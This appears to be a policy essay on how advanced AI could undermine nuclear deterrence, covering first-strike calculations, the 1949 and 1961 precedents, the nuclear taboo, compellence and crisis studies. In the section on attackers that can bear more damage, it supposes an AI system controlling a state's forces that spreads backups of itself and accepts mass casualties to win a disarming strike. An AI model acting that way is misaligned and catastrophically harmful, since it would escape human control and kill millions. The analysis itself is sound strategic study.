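### When the rival fears a capability that doesn't exist

B can also make the opposite mistake, and with AI it would have unusually little evidence to judge by. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior American officials still didn't believe their monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute recounts this to show how much harder it would be to recognize the arrival of superintelligence, which leaves nothing comparable to collect. B's intelligence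 service might see new data centres, large electricity bills and confident statements by executives, but all of these could exist with or without a way to find submarines.

Some fears will probably turn out to be unfounded. Stefanick (2025) argues that methods of protecting missile submarines are likely to improve faster than methods of threatening them, and expects the submarines to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond. If that is right, a government that expects AI to make the oceans transparent by 2035 is preparing for a capability that won't exist by then. Doing nothing would still be a large risk, because the government can't check Stefanick's forecast.

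B's cheapest response is to make its weapons harder to find. It can keep more trucks away from their garrisons, move them more often, and tell their crews to stay off the radio. Each has a drawback. Winter-Levy notes that trucks driving faster are more likely to have accidents. Radio silence makes it harder for B's leaders to reach the crews. In 1991, Iraq used landlines and couriers to communicate with its mobile missile crews, which helped hide them from American eavesdroppers. Long and Green think a state is unlikely to control nuclear forces this way, because contact would be slow and the weapons less secure.

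A larger arsenal helps B even if B doesn't know what A can do. If B doubles its force in the 300-weapon example, and A's chance of destroying each weapon stays the same, A's chance of destroying them all falls from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. But A may see the new weapons as preparation for an attack and build more of its own.

Launch on warning is faster to adopt if B already has good sensors, but it makes a false alarm much more dangerous. Suppose it would add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, or about 1 percent over a decade. B's leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that A can disarm them, and a 5 percent chance that A would use that capability within the decade if A had it. The risk of a disarming attack is 0.5 percent, so launch on warning would add more risk than it removed, even if it prevented the attack completely.

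Suppose a company in A announces a breakthrough, and B's leaders raise their estimate of the chance that A could disarm B from 10 to 50 percent. By the same calculation, they now put the risk of attack at 2.5 percent, and launch on warning looks like the safer choice, even though A's weapons have not changed. If the breakthrough was not real, B has accepted a greater risk of accidental war, in which A's cities would be the likely target.

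B could also authorize field commanders in advance to fire, which strategists call predelegation. This protects against an attack on the NC3 system, but it multiplies the number of people who can start a war. If 100 commanders each have a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of firing wrongly, perhaps because a broken radio convinces them that the capital has been destroyed, the total risk is again about 1 in 1,000 a year. Long and Green observed in 2015 that even states under severe threat had been reluctant to delegate the use of nuclear weapons, and that there was no available evidence that Pakistan had done so, despite strong pressures.

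These reactions can also hurt A. If A exaggerates what its AI can do and B disperses its missiles in response, A will find it harder to build a real disarming capability later. Some strategists see an advantage in provoking a rival this way. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing information so that competitors spend money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. That seems sensible if B builds useless radars, but much less so if it puts its missiles on high alert. The Modern War Institute advises American officials to be careful with sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons because such claims could intensify a nuclear competition with two rivals at once.

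B might also try to stop A from getting the capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that states have an incentive to wage preventive war if they merely believe AGI would let its owner dominate them.

### What Russia, China and North Korea are doing

Russia is the clearest example of a state responding to a capability that its rival lacks. American missile defences couldn't stop a large Russian attack, but Fearon thinks that these defences and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting them helped prompt Russia to develop the Poseidon torpedo. Russia was probably worried about what American defences might become. Weapons like Poseidon take many years to develop, so Russia would have started too late if it had waited for proof that the defences could stop its attack.

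Other parts of the Russian posture would make a disarming strike harder. Russia's nuclear policy, published in 2020 and revised in 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons when it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory. The Modern War Institute reports that Russia has also kept the Soviet-era Perimeter system. Both measures go back to Cold War fears of a surprise attack, so neither is a response to AI. They show that a state may keep such measures for decades, even during periods when its rival has little chance of disarming it.

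China has been making its nuclear force larger and faster to launch. It has built the silo fields described earlier, and the US Department of Defense has reported for several years that China is preparing part of its force to launch on warning, supported by new early-warning satellites and radars. A government that fears a disarming strike would be expected to make these changes, but they could also serve other purposes, such as discouraging American intervention over Taiwan. They began before the recent surge of interest in superintelligence, and there seems to be no public evidence that AI caused them. China also hasn't adopted every available protection, and like the United States, it has repeatedly committed itself to tight human control over nuclear decisions.

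In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute reads this as a possible interest in full automation, but the statement may describe orders already given to officers, or it may be a bluff. An attacker can't easily find out which, so it would have to allow for the chance that killing North Korea's leaders would start the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

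## Willingness to strike first

Leaders who are confident that a disarming strike would work must still be willing to launch it. No government has launched one, although the United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and a very large lead in 1961. Whether a state with advanced AI would act differently depends partly on what it could gain or lose by striking and on what its leaders expect to happen if they wait.

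### How large the prize must be

Let π be the chance that A's strike prevents all retaliation. Success brings A a prize worth V, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the strike costs I whether or not it works. If A does nothing, peace continues and A neither gains nor loses. On average, striking yields πV − (1 − π)D − I, which is better than waiting only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this threshold as a contrast to the race to build AGI, the paper's main subject. With D set at 100 and I at 1, it comes to:

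| Chance of success (π) | The prize must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 102 |

The middle row uses the previous section's estimate for leaders who see a 20 percent chance that their AI system's model of B is wrong. That doubt makes the required prize almost seven times larger. In the top row, A would strike for something worth a fiftieth of what retaliation would destroy, perhaps a disputed province. In the bottom row, A would have to value the prize more than everything it stood to lose.

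Tan assumes risk-neutral players, for whom a 1 percent chance of losing a hundred cities is as bad as losing one city for certain. Most leaders would probably find the gamble worse. If they weigh retaliation three times as heavily, D becomes 300, and the threshold at π = 0.89 rises from 13 to 38.

The formula also has no separate term for morality, so the people A would kill in B count only if A's leaders include them in I. It also leaves out domestic politics, the chance that officers might refuse the order, and the chance that allies might abandon A afterwards. A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. A leader who expects to be overthrown after losing a war may accept a gamble that would be terrible for everyone else.

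### When waiting is dangerous

In a severe crisis A's leaders may think that B is about to attack, and then waiting has a cost of its own. Let q be the chance that B attacks first, and suppose such an attack would also cost A 100. Waiting now yields −100q on average, and the threshold falls to

V > (I + (1 − π)D − 100q)/π

| Chance of success (π) | Prize needed if q is 0 | Prize needed if q is 5% | Prize needed if q is 10% | q at which A needs no prize |
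|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | none | none | 2% |
| 0.89 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 102 | 92 | 82 | 51% |

At π = 0.89, a 12 percent chance of being attacked is enough to make a strike worthwhile even if A gains nothing from striking. B's attack would probably do more harm than its retaliation, because B would fire its whole force, not just the weapons that survived A's strike. If the harm to A from that attack is 300, the figures in the last column fall to about 0.7, 4 and 17 percent.

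A crisis can also make A less willing to strike first, because A's strike is less likely to work if B disperses its trucks and submarines. If the crisis raised q to 10 percent but lowered π from its peacetime value of 0.89 to 0.5, the prize A would need to justify a strike would rise from 13 to 82.

In Tan's model of the AGI race, a system whose goals conflict with human ones harms the country that waited as much as the country that deployed it. The harm therefore cancels out when a country compares deploying with waiting, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. A nuclear first strike is different as long as a country can survive by waiting. The difference shrinks as leaders come to think that war will happen whatever they do.

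Their fear of attack may be a response to the other side's fear. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

It seems natural that these fears would feed on each other until somebody fired. Schelling built a small model to check. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known chance P of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. A side that waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is therefore better as long as

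P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, peace holds as long as the feared chance of attack is below 50 percent. If h is 0.9, meaning a successful surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, that chance must be below 10 percent.

The fears don't compound, which may have surprised Schelling himself. If both sides are below the limit, and both know it, neither has any reason to attack in self-defence, so neither has to worry that the other will. If one side's chance of attacking is above the limit, its opponent attacks to forestall it, and that side, knowing this, attacks too. A slightly higher estimate of the danger can therefore make war certain.

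A more reliable surprise attack lowers the limit. If each side has a chance Q of achieving surprise, peace can survive only if P, the feared chance of attack, is below 1 − Qh. With h at 0.9, the limit is 55 percent when Q is one half, but only 10 percent when surprise is certain. AI could therefore make war more likely by improving both sides' weapons, even if neither government became more aggressive. Schelling concludes that a state may benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to surprise, or even from paying to improve the other side's warning systems.

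The spiral returns once warning systems can make mistakes. A commander who is more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. The opponent then has more to fear and accepts weaker evidence too. In Schelling's model, this process may settle down or keep escalating, depending on the values assumed. Launch on warning carries the same danger.

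### The American monopoly, 1945–49

Until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, nobody could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. A few public figures called for preventive war or for an ultimatum backed by the bomb, but the US government adopted neither.

The attack would have been much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. The historian David Rosenberg found that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military kept none of them assembled, and a crew of 39 needed about two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender,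 and it thought the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe.

It was doubtful that the United States would gain much by striking first, and the Soviet Union could have retaliated without nuclear weapons. There were also moral objections. In July 1948, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, President Truman told a meeting that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women and children. Truman also kept the bombs in civilian custody. NSC 68, the government's strategy review of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because it probably wouldn't make the Kremlin capitulate and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

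American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that safety from nuclear retaliation isn't enough to make a state attack. It is weaker evidence of how a state would act if it could disarm its rival in an hour and also defeat the rival's army, because the Truman administration never had that option.

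### The first-strike study of 1961

The Berlin crisis is a closer parallel, because this time the enemy had nuclear weapons and a White House official worked out how to destroy them. In June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers agree by December to a settlement ending their ties to West Berlin. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The United States planned a series of ground operations to keep the access routes to West Berlin open, and if those failed it would have to consider nuclear war.

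The United States had one nuclear war plan, SIOP-62. The full force would have delivered roughly 3,400 weapons against military bases and cities in the Soviet Union and China, even if China was not in the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated in June that this attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The alert force alone would have killed about 80 million.

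Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, attacked this plan in a top-secret memorandum dated 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). He doubted that a president would order SIOP-62 in response to Soviet forces driving back three American divisions. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union would have warning of an attack this large, which made retaliation against American and European cities inevitable.

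Kaysen's alternative was a small surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases that the bombers would need on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. The attack on the staging bases could come an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. About 21 of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace. They would fly low, from many directions, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen thought the raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000.

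The memorandum lists several things that could go wrong. The Soviet Union might have more missile sites than American intelligence knew about, some of its bombers might be in the air, and its submarines might get close enough to fire. Kaysen claimed only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". He estimated that if a few megatons hit American cities, 5 to 13 million Americans would die, because a handful of large weapons could nearly wipe out New York and Chicago.

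Kaysen also had an answer to the problem of Soviet weapons that survived a first strike. The United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities were safe as long as American ones were. Keeping Soviet deaths low would leave the Soviet government with a great deal to lose. He called it "a matter of speculation" whether Soviet leaders would respond to the offer in time in the middle of a nuclear attack.

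Kaysen suggested that the real choice might be between the raid and SIOP-62, not between the raid and peace. SIOP-62 was expected to bring at least 16 million American casualties, so a strike with only a fair chance of success could look attractive by comparison. This is the effect of q in the formula. A gamble that makes no sense in peacetime becomes reasonable once leaders assume that the alternative is a larger war.

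Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, forwarded President Kennedy's questions for Thomas Power, the general in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles. One concern was that SIOP-62 was too inflexible to allow a limited surprise first strike if fighting over Berlin escalated. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes the brief surviving record of Kennedy's meeting with Power the next day. Power doubted intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He advised that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should locate the key Soviet nuclear targets and strike first.

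Kennedy didn't comment on this, but he asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch. The answer, a week later, was that fuelled missiles with alert crews needed 5 to 10 minutes and missiles on routine standby up to three hours. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 and in effect turned down Kaysen's idea, leaving Kennedy with no limited option. By then Kennedy and Khrushchev were writing to each other privately, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

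At a time of great American superiority, Kennedy's advisers gave him a plan for a disarming strike with much lower casualties than the official plan. The crisis eased before he had to decide, so he can't be said to have rejected the strike, but he seems to have put more effort into avoiding the choice than into preparing for it.

### Public opinion and the nuclear taboo

Some scholars explain this restraint by the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons at all. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that the taboo helped stop American leaders from using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, even when the enemy could not retaliate in kind. In the formula, the taboo would add to I, because A would suffer the consequences of breaking it however well the strike went.

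Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how deep the taboo goes among ordinary Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave a national sample a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both would kill about as many civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory. The researchers randomly varied the chance for the conventional strike:

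| Chance that the conventional strike works | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 19% |
| 70% | about 39% |
| 45% | about 51% |

The share of people who preferred the nuclear strike rose by more than 30 percentage points when the conventional strike was less effective. Few people should have changed their minds if most thought nuclear use was unthinkable.

Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, and the war that follows has already killed 10,000 American soldiers. The president can continue the invasion, which would kill about 20,000 more, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred it when it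 would kill two million.

These results weaken the case that public horror would stop a president, but they are less informative about presidents themselves. Reid Pauly's study of American war games from the Cold War, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found that the officials and experts who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The people in the surveys had a few minutes to think, and the researchers told them how likely each attack was to work. Neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. The experiments therefore measure something like I, and provide almost no evidence about how Americans would weigh D.

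### Low-yield weapons and the cost of killing

A strike that killed far fewer people might be much easier to order. Lieber and Press used the Pentagon's fallout software to compare two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Large warheads exploding at ground level would spread fallout that killed two to three million people across the Korean peninsula. A larger number of 0.3-kiloton bombs, exploding high enough to avoid heavy fallout, would endanger only the areas close to the targets.

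Pimpale treats the taboo as one of six barriers to a disarming strike, and expects accurate low-yield weapons to weaken it. Pimpale estimates that a strike with these weapons on a major nuclear power might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a death toll within the range of wars that governments already start.

Moral restraint matters most when AI has made a strike so likely to succeed that leaders have few other reasons to hesitate. Suppose that A's leaders would count killing millions of people as a cost of 20, and that low-yield weapons reduce this cost, I, from 20 to 1. At π = 0.99, the prize they need falls from 21 to 2. At π = 0.5, it falls only from 140 to 102, because most of the prize is needed to offset the risk of retaliation.

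Low casualties in B could also reduce the damage to A if its strike partly failed. By Kaysen's reasoning, B's leaders would have a reason not to fire their last few weapons if B still had its cities and people. If there is a 10 percent chance that some of B's weapons survive, and an even chance that B then holds its fire, the risk of retaliation falls to 5 percent. But A would be relying on B's leaders to judge calmly just after they had lost nearly all their nuclear weapons.

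Low-yield strikes may not change much, for several reasons. A 0.3-kiloton warhead has to land about ten times closer to a silo than a 300-kiloton one to destroy it. Some targets are close to cities, and mobile launchers may need larger explosions that cover more ground. A leader who believes in the taboo may also object to breaking it at all, since other states might then find it easier to use nuclear weapons. Kaysen's 1961 raid was expected to kill at most a hundredth as many people as SIOP-62, but it still didn't get into the war plan.

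### Attackers that can bear more damage

D depends on what the attacker values as well as on what B can destroy. Strategists disagreed widely about the losses Soviet leaders would accept, as the first section described. Advanced AI could widen the range of losses an attacker might accept by creating attackers that lose very little when their cities are destroyed.

An AI system can be copied, so destroying the computers it runs on doesn't necessarily destroy it. Suppose such a system controlled A's forces and cared only about the distant future. It could spread its computers widely and store backups underground. Losing 99 percent of its own side might then be acceptable if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition. If this lowers D from 100 to 5, an even chance of success is enough to justify a strike for a prize of 7, whereas the ordinary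 state in the first table would need a prize of 102. Such a system wouldn't need a particularly good disarming capability, so evidence that a strike would be far from perfect would offer little reassurance.

Human governments could also become somewhat more willing to strike first. A government today needs its population for labour, taxes and soldiers. If machines did most of the work and fighting, leaders in a deep bunker could lose millions of citizens and keep most of their power. They might still care about those citizens, but they would have lost a selfish reason to protect them. Elected leaders would probably be slower than dictators to accept such losses, because they need those citizens' votes.

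But rebuilding may be much harder than restoring a backup. AI systems need chips, electricity and spare parts, and a few plants make the most advanced chips with equipment from thousands of suppliers. An automated economy would have to reproduce all of that from the surviving 1 percent. Countries that had stayed out of the war would be far stronger than the winner.

B could also change its targets. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that put more emphasis on threatening the Soviet leadership and its instruments of control, partly because American officials thought Soviet leaders valued these more than they valued their population. Against an automated rival, B could aim its few surviving warheads at power stations, chip plants and the leaders' bunkers. Any attacker would probably have something B could threaten, at least while people are in charge.

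Leaders' statements are weak evidence of how much loss they would tolerate. In Moscow in 1957, Mao Zedong told other communist leaders that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. China tested its first bomb seven years later, then kept a small force for decades and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. One would hardly expect those policies from a government willing to lose half its people.

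### Acting before a lead closes

A state that can disarm its rival today may expect to lose that ability. Its leaders then have to compare striking now with facing a rival that has caught up. That prospect can motivate a strike in much the same way as the fear of an imminent attack. If A's leaders see a 15 percent chance that B, once it has caught up, will fight a war that inflicts a loss of 100 on A, then at π = 0.89 they would gain on average by striking now, even if the strike brought no other benefit.

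The American lead of 1961 was clearly temporary. The American Prospect (1994) describes a briefing to Kennedy that July, at which officials expected American missile superiority to peak around the end of 1963. The magazine presents this as planning for an American first strike, although some historians think the briefing dealt with a Soviet one. A later official paper, which the State Department has published in summary, gave an end date for the lead: by the end of the 1969 fiscal year, even 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion of defences would not keep American casualties below 30 million, which the paper called unacceptable. The United States did not use its lead to strike first, and it accepted a Soviet force that could destroy the country.

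American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, but neither country attacked. In other cases, the fear of losing a military advantage has contributed to war. In 1914, part of the German leadership wanted to fight before Russia finished a large rearmament programme, expected by about 1917. These leaders thought a war was coming anyway, and they did not face nuclear-armed opponents.

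A lead in AI could create this pressure more quickly than a lead in missiles did. If A expects to be ahead for only two years, its leaders can't wait for a calmer time to decide whether to strike. But the satellites, drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike would probably take years to build, even with help from AI, so A's lead might end before they were ready.

The rival, B, also faces a deadline. Pimpale lists several ways it could try to limit the gap in AI itself, such as disrupting A's supply of chips, corrupting its training data, sabotaging its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. These would work only before A had trained the systems it needed. B therefore has a reason to act while A is still building, and A's leaders know this and may fear an attack.

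## Political concessions from a disarming threat

A state that can disarm its rival may be able to get what it wants without striking, by telling the rival about this capability and demanding something in return for holding back. Strategists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent change what it is doing or give something up. Thomas Schelling distinguished it from deterrence in 1960, but *Militarized Compellent Threats* points out that researchers have studied deterrence far more.

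Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to do something visible, such as withdraw its troops, and everyone can see why, whereas a deterred state does nothing and can say it never planned to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, mention two further reasons: states tend to be more determined to keep what they have than to change things, and giving in can leave the target weaker when the next demand comes.

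### The steps of a compellent threat

For A's threat to work, B has to believe four things:

1. A can disarm it.
2. A would do so if B refused.
3. Giving in would cost B less than refusing.
4. A will stop once B has given in.

State A would find it difficult to convince state B that it can disarm B, because A has to prove its capability without helping B to counter it. The proof may also fail for a reason A doesn't know about. For example, if B keeps six warheads in a mine that A has never found, B can ignore A's demonstration.

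B can test the second belief by doing A's calculation for it. In the previous section, leaders who were 89 percent sure of preventing retaliation needed a prize worth 13, on a scale where retaliation would be a loss of 100. If they demand a border district worth only 5, and B knows roughly how sure they are, B can work out that they would expect to lose more than they gained by carrying out the threat. A larger demand would make A's threat more believable, but B would also resist it harder.

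The last two beliefs depend on what B expects to lose. B should give in if

chance of a strike × loss from a strike > value of the concession + expected cost of later demands

Suppose state A demands a district that state B values at 3. B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A can disarm it and, if A can, a 20 percent chance that A would strike if B refused. Refusing therefore carries a 10 percent chance of a strike. If B would lose 100 in a strike, its expected loss from refusing is 10, so it should give up the district. But if B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A will then demand something worth 20 next year, its expected loss from giving in is 3 + 10 = 13, and it should refuse.

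### When the demand is disarmament

A's most ambitious demand would be for B to give up its nuclear weapons, which could make A's advantage permanent. The weapons are worth little to B except as protection, so nearly all of B's expected loss from giving them up comes from what A might do next. If B sees a 30 percent chance that A would then take everything B values, worth 100, B expects to lose 30 by complying and still expects to lose 10 by refusing.

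With these numbers, B should disarm only if it thinks A is more likely to strike after a refusal than to dominate B after a surrender. It is hard for A to convince B of this, because anything that makes A seem ruthless enough to strike also makes B distrust its promise not to dominate.

Czechoslovakia faced a non-nuclear version of this problem when conceding to one German demand left it in no position to resist the next. In September 1938 Adolf Hitler called the Sudetenland, the country's German-speaking border region, his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to agree, and it gave up the region along with most of its border fortifications. In March 1939 Hitler told President Emil Hácha in Berlin that German troops were about to invade. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague, and Hácha signed a surrender.

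Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 deal as a way of disarming Libya before invading it. Libya had never had a working bomb, so the deal may have changed less than North Korea suggested, but a government that A asked to disarm would probably still think of what happened to Libya.

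Hácha's surrender also shows that an extreme demand can succeed. If B is almost certain that A will strike and that the strike will work, it expects to lose what A demands either way, and surrendering at least saves lives. B would have to be far more certain of this to surrender completely than to give up a small district.

A could ask for less at first, such as the retirement of one type of missile, but B could foresee that a series of small demands might add up to disarmament. A could also offer guarantees, but these would be hard to believe if A's lead in AI was still growing, because A could break them even more easily a year later. Checking that B had complied might be easier, because sensors that could find every weapon could also confirm that the weapons were gone. But if B doubted the sensors, it would be tempted to hide a few warheads and hand over the rest.

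Once A demands disarmament, B knows that it may soon lose its weapons. Instead of refusing or complying, B might disperse them, put them on launch on warning or, in desperation, fire them first. A gives up surprise by making the threat and may no longer be able to carry it out.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

A threat can also work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state puts its missiles on alert or sends warships towards an enemy blockade, and each step makes it more likely that an accident or a panicked officer will start a war. The opponent has to decide how much of this risk to accept.

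Fearon likens this contest to an auction, in contrast to wrestling, where the stronger side wins. The weaker state can keep bidding by raising the risk or by using a few nuclear weapons, which Fearon calls "piecemeal nuclear damage" in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

A simple model shows how strength and interest combine. Suppose a state loses its stake S if it gives way, and D if there is a nuclear war. Holding out is better as long as the chance of war is below

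highest acceptable risk = S/D

The state with the lower limit should give way first. In this table A's stake is always 5, and B would always lose 100 in a war:

| Situation | A's limit | B's limit | Who gives way first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would lose 100, B's stake is 5 | 5% | 5% | Unclear |
| A would lose 50, B's stake is 5 | 10% | 5% | B |
| A would lose 50, B's stake is 20 | 10% | 20% | A |
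| A would lose 2, B's stake is 20 | none | 20% | B |

In the second row, A wins because it has halved what it would lose in a war. In the third, A has the same military advantage but B cares four times as much, so A gives way. In the last row, A would lose less in a war than by giving way, so no amount of risk can make it give way, and the outcome again depends on military strength rather than willingness to run risks.

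Fearon uses the example of North Korea, whose nuclear arsenal, he argues, now makes it secure against invasion without a great-power ally. North Korea has fewer than half as many people as South Korea, about a fourteenth as many as the United States and a fiftieth as many as China. Before nuclear weapons, a state like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him, so he would take greater risks than any of them.

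North Korea shows that a weak state can resist coercion if it can hurt something its opponents value, but it is weaker evidence about how much nuclear weapons add. As Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to devastate it with conventional missiles. Before its first nuclear test in 2006, North Korea could threaten Seoul but had no proven bomb, and the United States still failed to stop its weapons programme.

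Winter-Levy says on 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. He says the United States still has limited influence over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of escalation. He describes this as an upper bound on coercion. Below that bound there is plenty of room for pressure through trade, technology and minor territorial disputes, and an American lead in AI might help with these even if Russia's deterrent remained intact.

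Fearon concludes that AGI would give a state only limited coercive leverage over a nuclear-armed one. This follows if AGI leaves the state in one of the first three rows of the table. Someone who expects AGI to put the state in the last row could accept everything Fearon says about auctions and still reject the conclusion, because they disagree with Fearon about invulnerability.

### Two studies of nuclear superiority

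In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether stronger nuclear forces help in a crisis, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, relying mostly on the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a long-running database of crises. He listed each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads, and as victorious if it achieved its basic goals. The superior states won 54 percent of the time (14 of 26) and the inferior ones 15 percent (4 of 26). Kroenig's explanation, which is in the second row of the table above, is that a state that would lose less in a war can run a higher risk.

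*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and threats from other states about 32 percent. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed, even when they had more nuclear weapons than the target. They argue that threats work best when the threatener could seize the thing in dispute, or could punish the target with little damage to its own interests, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

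The studies partly disagree because they made different comparisons. Kroenig compared the stronger and weaker sides when both had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear and non-nuclear states that made threats, and most of the targets had no nuclear weapons.

Their definitions of success differ too. A state can achieve its goals in a crisis without coercing anyone. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil. India achieved its main goal when they left, but Indian soldiers had retaken many of the positions by force, and the United States had pressed Pakistan to withdraw. Counting Kargil as a victory therefore gives little evidence about whether India's nuclear weapons helped. Sechser and Fuhrmann's stricter definition depends on whether the target complied with a demand, so it leaves out crises in which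 superiority helped a state resist another state's demand.

In an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset and defended his use of the ICB data. They criticized his article in return. Small samples make disputes like this hard to resolve. If better information led to three of Kroenig's 14 victories for the superior side being recoded as victories for the inferior side, the superior side's success rate would fall from 54 to 42 percent and the inferior side's would rise from 15 to 27 percent.

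Researchers have also questioned what "superiority" measures. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, propose that what matters is whether a state's weapons would survive an attack. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, also challenges the recent statistical findings, partly because a count of warheads is a crude measure of the nuclear balance. If AI allowed A to track all of B's submarines, a warhead count would show no change in the balance.

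Sechser and Fuhrmann's results may therefore be more informative about AI than Kroenig's, because a nuclear state that threatens a non-nuclear one is already safe from nuclear retaliation by its target, as A would be after disarming B. Such threats still often fail. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in January 1991, and Serbia refused NATO's terms for Kosovo in March 1999. In both cases the states making the threats had to fight, and they never used nuclear weapons.

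The United States was rarely willing to use nuclear weapons against such targets, and *Standoffs* notes that compellent threats have seldom mentioned nuclear weapons explicitly. An AI-equipped state, however, might be able to disarm B with few casualties and then seize what it wanted with conventional forces. If so, it would meet Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions for a successful threat much better than past nuclear states did.

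### Disputes that never become crises

Both studies could also miss the cases where superiority matters most. Suppose A is stronger than B in 20 disputes. In ten, B cares little and gives way before anyone makes a threat, so those disputes never enter a list of crises. In the other ten, B cares a great deal, and each side wins five. A researcher who looked only at the second ten would conclude that A's superiority was useless, although it may have settled the first ten.

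*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, by Downes and Glaser, focuses on how states select themselves into crises. If states can see a crisis coming, the weaker or less committed ones tend to drop out. Those that remain are fairly evenly matched, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand. If a threat comes as a surprise, the target had no chance to drop out, and nuclear capabilities should influence the result. Japan in 1945, one of the paper's case studies, is an obvious example because its leaders hadn't taken the atomic bomb into account when they went to war.

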